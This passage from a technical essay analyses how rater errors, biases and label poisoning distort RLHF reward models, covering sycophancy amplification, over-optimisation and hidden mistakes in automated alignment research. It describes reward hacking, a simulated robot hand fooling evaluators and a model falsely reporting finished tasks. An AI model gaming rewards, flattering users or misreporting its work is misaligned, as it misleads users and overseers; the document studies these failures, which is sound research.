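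$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$$

For a target error of 5%, the limit is about 4.8% bad labels. For example, 1,000 correctly labelled comparisons might include 50 with a polished but wrong answer. An adversary adds another 50 of the same kind with the labels reversed. The learner now has 50 labels for each verdict on polished wrong answers and can't tell which are correct. If it picks the wrong verdict, it errs on 5% of ordinary comparisons, although only 50 of the 1,050 labels were bad.

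Random flips at a rate of 40% would leave about 30 of the original 50 labels correct, which is still a majority. Random noise spreads over every kind of comparison, while an adversary can concentrate all the errors on one kind. The overall share of correct labels is therefore a poor predictor of what a reward model will learn.

Shared human biases fall between random noise and malicious errors. Nobody chooses the raters' mistakes to do the most damage, so the malicious bound is too pessimistic for most datasets. But biased errors cluster on particular kinds of answer, and a policy can produce more of those answers as it trains.

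### Correcting the loss

Training a reward model means minimising a loss, a number that is large when the model gave a low probability to the recorded choice. In 2013, Nagarajan Natarajan and colleagues described a way to adjust such a loss for random flips. Write ℓ(A) for the ordinary loss when the label is A and ℓ(B) for the loss when it is B. If flips are equally common in both directions, the corrected loss for a label of A is

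$$\tilde\ell(A) = \frac{(1-\rho)\,\ell(A) - \rho\,\ell(B)}{1-2\rho}$$

and the one for a label of B swaps the two letters. Averaged over the possible flips, the corrected loss equals the loss the model would have had on the intended label.

Suppose the reward model gives A a 73% chance, so that ℓ(A) is 0.31 and ℓ(B) is 1.31. If ρ is 0.2, the corrected losses are −0.02 for a label of A and 1.65 for a label of B. A rater who means A chooses the label A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, so the corrected loss averages 0.31, which is equal to ℓ(A).

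The same correction works for preference labels. A developer can also account for flipped labels in the prediction by training the reward model so that (1 − 2ρ)σ(r_A − r_B) + ρ matches the observed share of votes for A.

Labelling errors can need correcting even when they don't change the order of the answers, because random flips shrink large score gaps proportionally more than small ones. Suppose 99% of careful raters would reject a dangerous answer in favour of a safe one, and 60% would reject a clumsy answer in favour of a fluent one. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the score gaps are 4.6 and 0.4, a ratio of about 11. With a fifth of the labels flipped, the gaps become 1.35 and 0.24, a ratio of less than six. A policy trained on these scores would accept more danger for the same gain in fluency.

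The correction needs the right flip rates and assumes they are the same for every comparison. If raters err 5% of the time on plain answers and 60% of the time on polished wrong ones, no single flip rate ρ can correct the labels for both.

### A model of the rater

The usual model of a fallible rater is called Boltzmann rationality. It says that people choose better answers more often, and that their choices are more reliable when the difference is larger:

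$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(r_A - r_B)\big)$$

A rater whose rationality parameter β is 0 chooses at random, and one with a very large β always picks the better answer. This β is not the one that sets optimisation pressure. When two answers' scores differ by 1, the rater picks the better one 52% of the time if β is 0.1, 73% if it is 1, and 95% if it is 3. The Bradley–Terry formula is the case where β is 1.

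The Boltzmann-rational model assumes that all human error comes from how people choose. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that a perfectly Boltzmann-rational person would have to estimate the rewards perfectly. Someone who believes that antibiotics treat flu doesn't meet that requirement, however carefully they choose.

A fixed β also doesn't correct bias. If 75% of the labels favour the wrong answer, a reward model with a β of 1 scores that answer 1.1 points higher than the right one. With a β of 0.1 the gap grows to 11 points, and the wrong answer still ranks first. β can change the order only if it varies between labels.

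In *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan (2024) adjusted the Bradley–Terry model for how reliable a rater's feedback is likely to be, and found that the resulting models gave more weight to factual accuracy. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) object that such methods judge reliability by the situation and ignore what the rater chose. They prefer to give extra weight to a rater who gets a misleading question right.

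Their example of a misleading question is the Linda problem, in which people read about a politically active philosophy graduate. Most say that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. A label for the wrong answer probably reflects this bias, while a label for the right one suggests that the rater was not misled.

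Horter and colleagues have a language model estimate the probability D that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias. They then set β for that label to

$$\beta = \sigma\big(k\,(\theta - D)\big)$$

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half and k sets how sharply it falls. If k is 10 and θ is 0.5, a label with a D of 0.2 gets a β of 0.95 and one with a D of 0.8 gets 0.05.

If three labels favour the biased answer for every one that favours the correct answer, the correct answer scores higher only when its label has more than three times the β of each of the others. The ratio in this example is well above three. A judge that barely separates the labels, giving a D of 0.45 to one and 0.55 to the others, would produce a ratio of only 1.6, and the biased answer would still score higher.

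### What the adjustment achieved

Horter and colleagues tested this with simulated raters on questions designed to trigger 29 cognitive biases. They trained a reward model on the raters' labels, then trained a small Mistral language model on the reward model's scores. Before training, the language model answered 42.4% of the test questions correctly.

| Share of labels favouring the biased answer | Correct answers with β fixed at 1 | Correct answers with adjusted β |
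|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 in 4 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 in 6 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The middle column shows how sharply a trained model can respond to wrong labels. When a quarter of the labels were right, the model followed the majority and got almost all of its answers wrong, rather than three quarters of them. Lower fixed values of β did no better, as we would expect.

Adjusting β made a large difference, mostly because of the judge. The simulated labels favoured the biased answer by the same ratio on every question, so only the judge's verdicts could show which answer was correct. The judge identified the more biased answer 82% of the time. A developer with such a judge could train on its verdicts alone, and comparing the two approaches would show how much the raters' labels add.

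Horter and colleagues also relied on known answers. They used 20 annotated examples of each bias to find the biases on which the judge was usually wrong, and reversed its verdicts on those biases. They chose k and θ using questions with known answers.

On the 21 biases where the judge was right more than 85% of the time, accuracy was over 80 percentage points higher than with a fixed β. On the four where the judge was right less than 55% of the time, accuracy was at most one point higher. The model trained with a fixed β was right less than 2% of the time overall, so a poor judge had almost no room to lower accuracy. Horter and colleagues find it reassuring that a poor judge did no harm, but the untrained model is a better baseline for those four biases.

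Human raters would also make errors that the judge shares. The simulated errors were textbook fallacies, which probably appear many times in a language model's training data. A judge that also favors a confident tone would give a low D to the labels that need correcting.

### What raters believe about the model

Raters' choices may also depend on their beliefs about the system they are training. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. The short road is better for a perfect driver, but if a rater prefers it because they assume the car will drive perfectly, and the trained car drives badly, the car may go over the edge. Dandekar and colleagues argue that raters should judge by the best performance the system can reach after training, which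 may be well short of perfect.

To find out whether such beliefs affect labels, the researchers showed one group of people a video of a simulated car driving safely and another group a video of the car drifting across lanes and crashing. A third group saw no video. Everyone then compared pairs of legal drives, one faster and one more cautious. Of 259 participants, 146 passed the attention checks, and the analysis used 46 from each group.

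People who saw the crashes favoured the cautious drives more than people who saw the safe driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from people who saw no video. The analysis included only answers that participants said they were extremely confident about. The crash video may have made people think about danger in general without changing what they expected this car to learn.

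Dandekar and colleagues also simulated an agent that sometimes moves at random on a grid with a cliff, and varied how often the simulated rater thought this happened. The agent generally did best when the rater's belief was right. But when the agent moved at random 10% of the time, it scored 3.1 with a rater who thought it never did and 1.5 with a rater who knew the correct rate.

One suggestion is to tell raters about the system's known limits, or to show them its current behaviour periodically during training. This would be easy to try, but raters who see frequent failures may start to prefer caution even where the system is competent.

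Raters can also be wrong about what the system has just done. In an early OpenAI experiment, a simulated robot hand learned to hover between the camera and a ball because evaluators watching the video thought it was grasping the ball. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes treating such feedback as a judgment of what the evaluator believed had happened. Approval of the hovering hand would then count as approval of grasping the ball.

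The theory treats a rating as the sum of the values the rater places on the features they believe are present. Suppose a rater gives 7 to an answer that seems accurate and warm, and 5 to one that seems accurate but cold. Accuracy is worth 5 to this rater and warmth is worth 2. A developer who knows that the warm answer was wrong can infer that its true value is 2, although the rater gave it 7.

This works only if the rater's beliefs vary enough. If every answer seemed both accurate and warm, the developer would know that the two features are worth 7 together, but not how to divide the 7 between them. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears when the rater's beliefs span, in the linear-algebra sense, all the combinations of features that can occur. They suggest using large AI models to estimate what raters believe, but haven't tested this. To tell that the rater wrongly believed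 an answer was accurate, the developer must already have some way of checking its accuracy.

### Why behaviour alone isn't enough

All these corrections assume something about how raters go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that raters' choices cannot reveal both their preferences and their errors without further assumptions.

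One model of human behaviour divides a person into a reward function R, which describes what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, π = p(R). For any R, some planner produces the same π, such as one that ignores R and always behaves that way.

Suppose a rater always picks the kind but wrong answer about antibiotics. They may value kindness and choose well, or value accuracy and be misled by the answer's confident tone. Or they may want nothing in particular and pick such answers out of habit. Watching more choices won't show which explanation is right, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

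Scientists often deal with this sort of ambiguity by choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. By this measure, some absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be, including that the person wants nothing and just acts that way. The measure also can't distinguish a reward function from its opposite. If we reverse the reward function and have the planner pursue the opposite of whatever reward function it is given, the behaviour stays the same and the program is barely longer.

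The result depends on a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the true explanation is very short. The further claim that sensible explanations are more complicated than the absurd ones rests on an informal argument rather than a proof.

People still infer what others want all the time, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people must share assumptions, which the two call normative assumptions, that didn't come from observation alone. Asking raters to explain their choices doesn't remove the need for such assumptions, because an explanation is also behaviour, and taking it as sincere is an assumption.

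The problem is less serious for factual questions, because a developer can check whether antibiotics treat flu without working out what the rater wanted. The problem is most serious when the raters' wishes are themselves the standard. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that it may be paternalistic to let a language model decide that a person's stated preference isn't their real one.

### How far modest assumptions go

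Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested two assumptions that might be enough for an observer to learn a person's biases. One is that the observer knows what the person wanted in some of the tasks and can learn the biases from those. The other is that the person is close to rational, so the observer can start from a rational planner and adjust it to fit the person's behavior.

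They simulated people moving around a grid with rewards in some squares. Some were short-sighted, some gave in to nearby temptations, and some were too confident or too cautious about the risk of slipping. The researchers inferred the rewards from this behaviour, planned a route from them, and measured how much of the best possible reward the route collected.

| What the observer assumes | Average share of the best possible reward |
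|---|---|
| Wants are known in some tasks | 89.5% |
| The person is close to rational | 86.4% |
| The person is Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| The person is perfectly rational | 67.0% |
| Nothing about rationality | 2.6% |

The bottom row is what we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's result, but the top two rows show that progress is still possible. However, the "some tasks" with known answers accounted for 7,000 of the 8,000 demonstrations, and a company would normally have far fewer known answers.

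Learning the biases also required a neural network that could only plan approximately, and the approximation lost far more than the learning gained. For simulated people who made no random errors, an exact planner that assumed they were rational recovered between 87.5% and 98.9% of the reward, usually more than either learning method. It failed badly for several simulated people who did make random errors. Shah and colleagues conclude that, for now, developers need to combine known biases with learning from data.

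### How accurate the model of the rater must be

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with various biases and found that modelling them wrongly, as Boltzmann-rational, harmed inference far more than the biases themselves did. For example, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because they can't see a bigger one further away. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the distant reward can't be much bigger.

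No model of human behaviour will be exactly right, so it matters how much a small error in the model can distort the reward function learned with it. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that, in the worst case, an arbitrarily small error in the model can lead to a very large error in the reward function. Their proof relies on the model being wrong about exactly the actions that appear in the data, and real biases are unlikely to produce that pattern.

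The encouraging result requires behaviour to respond smoothly to what a person wants. Roughly, making chocolate more rewarding must never lead someone who already prefers it to switch to vanilla. If θ* stands for the true reward parameters and θ̃ for the inferred ones, then on average

$$\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \le \frac{2}{c} \times \text{error in the model of the person}$$

The error on the right-hand side is measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, and c is larger when the data determine the rewards more precisely. Halving the model's error therefore halves the upper bound on the squared error in the rewards.

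Hong and colleagues found the same pattern with simulated biases and with ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game. The players often misjudged gravity and crashed before reaching the landing pad. The closer the assumed model came to how the players really played, the more accurately the researchers could infer where they were trying to land.

This supports working on better models of raters, though the study used demonstrations rather than comparisons between answers. Even when the size of the error is limited, two answers with close scores can still be ranked in the wrong order. The bias that moved answer B from 40% to 55% changed the score difference by only about 0.6, enough to put the wrong answer ahead.

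### What a test with added noise can establish

Researchers often test a method's robustness by adding random noise to the feedback. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) did this with simulated agents on a grid with a real goal and "trap" squares, which gave a reward despite being bad outcomes. Singha's method gives less weight to a reward when simulated annotators disagree about it, or when several copies of the agent's value estimate disagree. As Gaussian noise in the annotations rose from 0% to 30%, safety violations by ordinary agents rose from 6.2 to 23.4 on average. With Singha's method, they rose only from 0.3 to 0.4.

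The annotators made this easier than it sounds. According to the paper's appendix, all three gave the true reward plus random noise, and one of them was five times as noisy on trap squares as elsewhere. Disagreement was therefore a good sign of a trap because the simulation had put it there. (The main text describes the annotators differently, with one consistently tempted by the traps.)

Suppose instead that all three annotators overrate the trap by three points. Their average rises by three, but their disagreement stays the same, so the method treats the reward as no less reliable than before. Singha acknowledges that the method would preserve systematic bias in the feedback. The test shows that an agent can tolerate noisy annotations when disagreement marks where the reward is wrong, but it provides no evidence about errors that annotators share.

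Counting violations can also make an agent that does very little look safe. In the smallest grid, Singha's agent ended with a true return of about −4.0. Each step subtracts 0.1, an episode lasts at most 40 steps and reaching the goal adds 10, so an agent that avoided the trap but never reached the goal would score −4.0. A more informative test would shift all the annotators' ratings of the trap in the same direction, and measure how often the agent reaches the goal as well as how often it enters the trap.

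## How training enlarges a small bias

Suppose something raters have in common, such as strain from their working conditions, makes them choose the warmer of two answers 53% of the time instead of 50%. A bias this small is hard to notice in the labels, but training can make it much larger, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate.

By the Bradley–Terry formula, a 53% share corresponds to a score difference of ln(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12. Training then pushes the policy towards high scores, with a penalty of strength λ for drifting away from the starting model. (This λ is 1/β in the training objective given earlier, so a smaller λ means more optimisation pressure.) If training finds the best possible balance between score and penalty, the odds of the warm answer against the plain one rise by a factor of

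$$\exp\left(\frac{\Delta r}{\lambda}\right)$$

where Δr is the score difference.

| Penalty strength λ | Factor by which the odds rise | Share of warm answers, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.13 | 53% |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 77% |
| 0.05 | 11 | 92% |

The policy reproduces the raters' split when λ is 1 and exaggerates it when λ is smaller, even with the same raters and reward model.

The formula describes an ideal policy, and real training falls short of it. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) compared three common training methods on two tasks. For the same amount of drift, all three gained substantially less reward than the theoretical maximum.

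The bias also matters less when raters score the answers differently for other reasons. If the plain answer scores a full point higher for accuracy and λ is 0.1, the odds of the model giving the warm answer are about 1 to 22,000 without the bias and 1 to 6,600 with it. A small bias does the most harm when raters otherwise value the answers equally, including when they can't tell a right answer from a wrong one.

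Random flips have the opposite effect. If a fifth of the labels flip at random, the 53% becomes 51.8%, the score difference shrinks to 0.07, and the factor at λ = 0.1 falls from 3.3 to 2.1. Raising λ to 0.17 would do the same. For small score differences, random flips therefore act like weaker optimisation, which a developer can offset by lowering λ. But no value of λ can offset a bias, because optimisation always moves probability towards the higher score.

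### Which answers gain probability

A real policy chooses among an enormous number of answers. Shapira and colleagues work out how optimisation changes the frequency of any kind of behaviour across all of them, and apply the result to agreement with a user who is wrong. The ideal policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}}{Z}$$

Each answer's probability under the starting model is multiplied by a weight that grows exponentially with its score. Z is the average weight, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Now let g be 1 for an answer that agrees with the user's false belief and 0 for one that corrects it. Their covariance theorem says that

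$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[g] = \frac{1}{Z}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}\big(g,\ e^{r/\lambda}\big)$$

The left side is the change in the rate of agreement. The covariance is positive when agreeing answers have a larger average weight than correcting ones, so optimisation makes the policy more sycophantic in exactly that case.

If the starting model agrees with a share p of false beliefs, and the average weights of agreeing and correcting answers are m₁ and m₀, the new share is

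$$\frac{p\,m_1}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

If agreeing answers have twice the average weight of correcting ones, agreement rises to 33% when p is 20%, but only to 0.2% when p is 0.1%. Optimisation therefore adds few agreeing answers when the starting model is sure of the facts, because such a model rarely gives them to begin with.

When optimisation is weak (large λ), the weight e^{r/λ} is close to 1 + r/λ. Agreement then changes by about p(1 − p)/λ times the mean reward gap, which Shapira and colleagues define as the average score of agreeing answers minus that of correcting answers. If the gap is positive, weak optimisation increases agreement.

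Under strong optimisation, a few very high scores can matter more than the average. Suppose every correcting answer scores 1, while nine in ten agreeing answers score 0 and the tenth, which is unusually persuasive, scores 2. Correcting answers score higher on average (1 against 0.2), and under light training, with λ at 1, agreement falls from 50% to 38%. Under stronger training, with λ at 0.2, agreement rises to 94%, and nearly all the agreeing answers are the persuasive kind. A developer who tested this reward model only with light training would conclude that it reduces sycophancy.

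Best-of-N selection follows a similar rule. If U is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than a given answer, selection multiplies that answer's probability by N × U^(N−1). With N at 64, an answer at the 99th percentile becomes 34 times as likely, and an average one is almost never chosen.

### Why a majority of votes is the wrong measure

To predict the mean gap from raters' choices, Shapira and colleagues look at mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it. Their bias statistic is the average log-odds that raters choose the agreeing answer:

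$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{1 - P(y_1 \succ y_0)}\right]$$

Here y₁ is a randomly chosen answer that agrees, and y₀ is a randomly chosen answer that corrects. If raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry model and the reward model has learned them perfectly, B equals the mean gap.

Very weak optimisation can reduce agreement even when raters choose it more than half the time, because scores depend on log-odds, which become extreme when raters nearly always make the same choice. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers are tactful, and raters prefer them to a correction 60% of the time. The rest are grovelling, and raters prefer them only 1% of the time. Raters then choose agreement in 54% of mixed pairs, but B is (0.9 × 0.41) − (0.1 × 4.60), or about −0.09, so agreeing answers score lower on average.

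This example also shows that the mean gap can be a poor guide for a developer. Once λ falls below about 10, the grovelling answers have little effect and agreement increases, reaching 98% at λ = 0.1. A majority vote can also fail under strong optimisation. In the earlier example with the persuasive answers, raters would prefer the correction in 68% of mixed pairs, but agreement still reached 94%. The most reliable measure is the average weight of each kind of answer at the λ the developer will use.

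Real preferences also don't fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Shapira and colleagues prove that a positive B still guarantees a positive mean gap if the reward model's predictions on mixed pairs are accurate enough. When the bias is small, the predictions must be very accurate. If all the choice probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, a B of 0.12 guarantees a positive gap only when the predictions are off by less than about one percentage point on average.

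They conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because that person may share the mistaken belief. This would fit the pattern in Chatbot Arena, where people vote on replies to their own prompts, but the conjecture is untested.

### How often reward models favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues measured the gap on factual questions to which a user had added their own belief. In one prompt, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, and adds, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to put accuracy first. Three public reward models, of 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, scored the answers.

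On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. The share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged a previous answer with "Are you sure?"

The researchers then divided the prompts by the direction of the gap and ran best-of-N selection on answers from a different language model. As N grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement and fell on prompts where it favoured correction. That language model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

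The instructions affected style as well as agreement. Answers written to support a user may sound more encouraging, and the researchers didn't control for tone or length, so some of the gap may be a preference for that style. Some prompts contain no false belief to correct. In one, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue. The published list of prompt types also includes one in which the user suggests the correct answer.

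The experiment tests only the second half of the theory. It shows that a gap in the scores predicts how selection changes behaviour, even for answers from another model. The researchers didn't measure raters' choices on these prompts, so the results don't show that biased raters caused the gap.

### A penalty for agreement

A developer could try to cancel the gap by subtracting a penalty a from the score of every answer that agrees with a false belief. This multiplies the average weight of agreeing answers by e^{−a/λ}. Agreement stays at its starting rate if the reduced weight equals that of the correcting answers, so that e^{−a/λ}m₁ = m₀. Solving for a gives

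$$a = \lambda \ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

If m₁ is already no larger than m₀, no penalty is needed.

For a constant score difference of 0.12, the penalty is 0.12 at every λ. In the example with the persuasive answers, the penalty is zero when λ is 1 and 0.54 when λ is 0.2, so a developer who increases the optimisation pressure has to recalculate it.

Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the policies no more sycophantic than the starting model, this correction produces the one closest to the ordinary RLHF policy, as measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is because it changes the balance between answers that agree with the user and answers that correct them, but leaves the relative odds within each group unchanged. In practice, a developer would probably use one average penalty for all prompts.

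The penalty doesn't remove sycophancy that the starting model had. It also requires someone to know when the user is wrong, since penalising all agreement would teach the policy to contradict users who are right. The researchers didn't test the penalty, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar one reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection.

The penalty's main weakness is that it relies on a detector to recognise agreement, and an answer can endorse a belief through what it leaves out, without saying "you're right". Suppose the starting model corrects the user 50% of the time, agrees openly 45% of the time, and agrees in a veiled way that the detector misses 5% of the time. Both kinds of agreement score 0.12 higher than correction, and the penalty removes that advantage only from open agreement. Veiled agreement then grows from 5% of answers to 15% with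 λ at 0.1, and to 37% with λ at 0.05. Measured agreement would fall, because the detector counts only open agreement.

### When random errors stop being random

Random label errors do much less harm than bias, but the difference shrinks once a reward model has learned from them, because the model then repeats the same wrong scores.

Optimisation then selects answers with high scores, which tend to be the ones scored too high. Suppose the true quality of a model's answers follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and standard deviation of 1. Reward model 1 adds an independent error, also with a standard deviation of 1, to every score. Reward model 2 scores 99% of answers perfectly but gives the other 1% a score of 10 regardless of quality, perhaps because they contain a phrase that appeared in a few mislabelled comparisons. The table shows averages for the answer that wins best-of-N selection.

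| N | Reward model 1: winner's score | Reward model 1: winner's true quality | Reward model 2: winner's true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.50 |
| 64 | 3.31 | 1.66 | 1.23 |
| 256 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 0.22 |

With reward model 1, half of the winner's score is error, but answers still improve as N grows. With reward model 2, quality rises and then falls sharply, because by N = 256 there is a 92% chance that at least one candidate is overrated. A test on typical answers would still favour reward model 2, since it ranks ordinary pairs more accurately and gives better results when N is small, but it is the wrong choice for heavy optimisation.

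Unlike a bias that raters share, these errors depend on which labels happened to be wrong and how the training run went, so a reward model trained on new labels would probably overrate different answers. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that optimising a policy for one reward model could fail to improve its score from another, even when both had learned from the same data. Averaging several reward models reduced the problem but did not remove the errors they all made.

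Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that as a developer averages more independently trained reward models, the policy approaches the one that the models' long-run average score would produce. If that average is biased, the policy ends up with the same bias.

### Over-optimisation

Over-optimisation occurs when a policy's score from the reward model keeps rising while its true quality falls. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect in 2022. To have a true score for comparison, they used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters and trained other reward models on its choices. As they optimised policies for these learned reward models, the gold score rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, then levelled off or fell.

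The gold model's labels always favoured the answer it scored higher, so none were wrong. Over-optimisation can therefore happen without wrong labels, because a reward model trained on limited data will still score some answers incorrectly.

More data allows more optimisation, but the returns diminish quickly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive an upper limit on the improvement in true score:

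$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of true scores, and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Increasing K raises the limit only until K reaches the logarithm on the right. Beyond that point, the data can't support any further gain, and the policy risks exploiting errors instead. Because of the square root and the logarithm, doubling the limit set by the data requires raising the number of comparisons to roughly its fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion.

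To test this, they had a reward model with 70 billion parameters label up to 300,000 comparisons and trained much smaller reward models on the labels. The highest gold score that best-of-N selection reached grew with the square root of log M, as the theory predicts. This fitted far better than growth in proportion to M or to the square root of M. But log M fitted nearly as well, and the smallest reward model's results couldn't distinguish between the two.

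Aouad and colleagues also repeated the test with random errors in 33.6% of the labels. The trend persisted, though the fit was slightly looser, and they suggest that averaging out the noise takes more data. These errors were milder than flips spread evenly across all pairs of answers, because they fell mostly on pairs with similar scores.

Experiments of this kind can't show the effect of a bias that raters share, because they treat the gold model's scores as correct. If the gold model represented raters who like flattery, a more flattering policy would get a higher gold score, and the curve would show this as an improvement.

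### How large the errors can get

*Over-optimisation* need not end in a collapse. With reward model 1 in the table, quality never declines. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes a result that early improvement followed by decline is inevitable for a broad class of methods, including best-of-N. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) cites a proof that best-of-N over-optimises at large N when the reward model has a fixed estimation error. This can't be true for every kind of error, because reward model 1 is a counterexample.

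Large errors are especially harmful because, as Monteiro Paes and colleagues show, an error multiplies an answer's weight in the policy by e^{error/λ}. Overrating an answer by one point makes its weight 2.7 times too large when λ is 1, and about 22,000 times too large when λ is 0.1. They describe the resulting loss as growing exponentially, but it can't exceed the difference in quality between the best and worst answers.

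The penalty for drift is meant to keep training from amplifying such errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that whether it can do this depends on how common very large errors are. If the errors are light-tailed, meaning that huge ones are extremely rare, loosening the penalty can raise the best policy's true quality without limit. If they are heavy-tailed, some policies get an arbitrarily high reward but are no better than the starting model.

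Suppose the chance that an answer is overrated by more than t points is 1/t², a heavy tail. One answer in a trillion is then overrated by at least a million points. A policy that gives such answers one time in a thousand, and otherwise behaves like the starting model, raises its average reward by at least 1,000 points. Its KL divergence from the starting model is only about 0.02, so the KL penalty is negligible, yet 999 answers in 1,000 are no better than before. If the errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point, an equally rare answer would be overrated by about seven points, and the same policy would gain only 0.007 points.

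Kwa and colleagues searched for extreme scores in existing reward models and found them consistent with light tails, though they warn that future sources of reward may differ. Even without heavy tails, errors can do harm at realistic levels of optimisation. Reward model 2 never gives an overrated answer a score above 10, so a large enough search would find an excellent answer that scores higher, but it would take about 10²³ candidates.

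### Mistakes that reviewers miss

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute apply the same reasoning to AI safety research. Some developers hope that AI agents will do much of the work of making later, more capable AI systems safe. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this research could lead to the conclusion that a dangerous system is safe, even if no agent is trying to sabotage it. One of their reasons is that training agents on human approval makes their research look correct to reviewers, so the mistakes that remain tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch.

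The argument assumes that reviewers consistently miss certain mistakes. This is most plausible for questions without a clear test, such as whether an experiment on a weak model is evidence about a stronger one. Bowkis and colleagues point out that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travels through an "aether", despite a lack of evidence. The assumption is less plausible for a proof that a program can check, though even work that seems clear-cut requires judgment about which experiments to run and how to present them.

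The argument also assumes that approval determines what training rewards, but developers now train models partly on tasks with automatic checks. Good habits learned on those tasks may carry over to research that nobody can check, though Bowkis and colleagues argue that nobody can confirm this without a way to evaluate that research. Automatic checks also have gaps, and the same selection would favour mistakes that get through them.

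If both assumptions hold, a growing share of the remaining mistakes will be ones that reviewers miss, but this alone needn't make the research worse. Suppose 70% of an agent's papers are sound, 20% contain a visible mistake and 10% contain a hidden one. Reviewers reject the papers with visible mistakes and approve all the others equally. After enough training, the visible mistakes disappear and the share of sound papers rises to 87.5%, while the other 12.5% contain hidden mistakes. The danger is that reviewers who no longer find any mistakes may conclude that none are left.

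The outcome is much worse if reviewers slightly prefer papers with hidden mistakes, perhaps because a false result can be neater than a true one. If they choose such a paper over a sound one 53% of the time, its odds rise by the same factors as the warm answer's. Papers with hidden mistakes then make up 32% of the total when λ is 0.1 and 61% when λ is 0.05. The stronger claim in Bowkis and colleagues, that AI research could end up with more errors than human research, therefore needs a reason why reviewers would prefer the flawed work or why agents would make more hidden mistakes to begin with. Bowkis and colleagues suggest one such reason, that agents may make mistakes no human would, and reviewers may not think to look for them.

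Human scientists also depend on reviewers' approval, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that human research contains undetected errors. They claim that AI research is optimised more strongly for approval. This is plausible, because training can adjust a model directly using a very large number of judgments, but Bowkis and colleagues don't measure the difference.

Another objection is that science corrects itself, as physics did when it abandoned the aether. The reply is that a false assurance of safety could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone found the mistake. This reply is convincing for the final decision to release a system, but less so for the many smaller results behind it, which other researchers can test on weaker models first. Repeating the work with more agents may not help much, since agents trained on the same reward model inherit its biases, and their papers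 can all rest on the same wrong assumption.

The examples Bowkis and colleagues give from current models are stronger evidence that models will mislead people than that they can do so undetected. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing impossible coding tasks in 29% of cases, and the researchers acknowledge that many such errors are still relatively easy to catch. The experiment in which RLHF led evaluators to accept more wrong answers is closer to what the researchers predict, but it involved short questions and programs.

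They suggest studying tasks that experts can judge and non-experts can't. A researcher could train an agent on the non-experts' approval and have experts count the hidden mistakes per hundred papers before and after training. If only the visible mistakes became rarer, the hidden ones would make up a larger share of all mistakes, but their number would rise only slightly, as in the first calculation. A large rise would show that training on approval was producing more hidden mistakes.

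## Choosing corrections for each kind of error

A correction that works on one kind of error can have no effect on another, or make it worse. Designers of an oversight process therefore need to find out which errors the overseers make before choosing a correction.

### Testing the overseers

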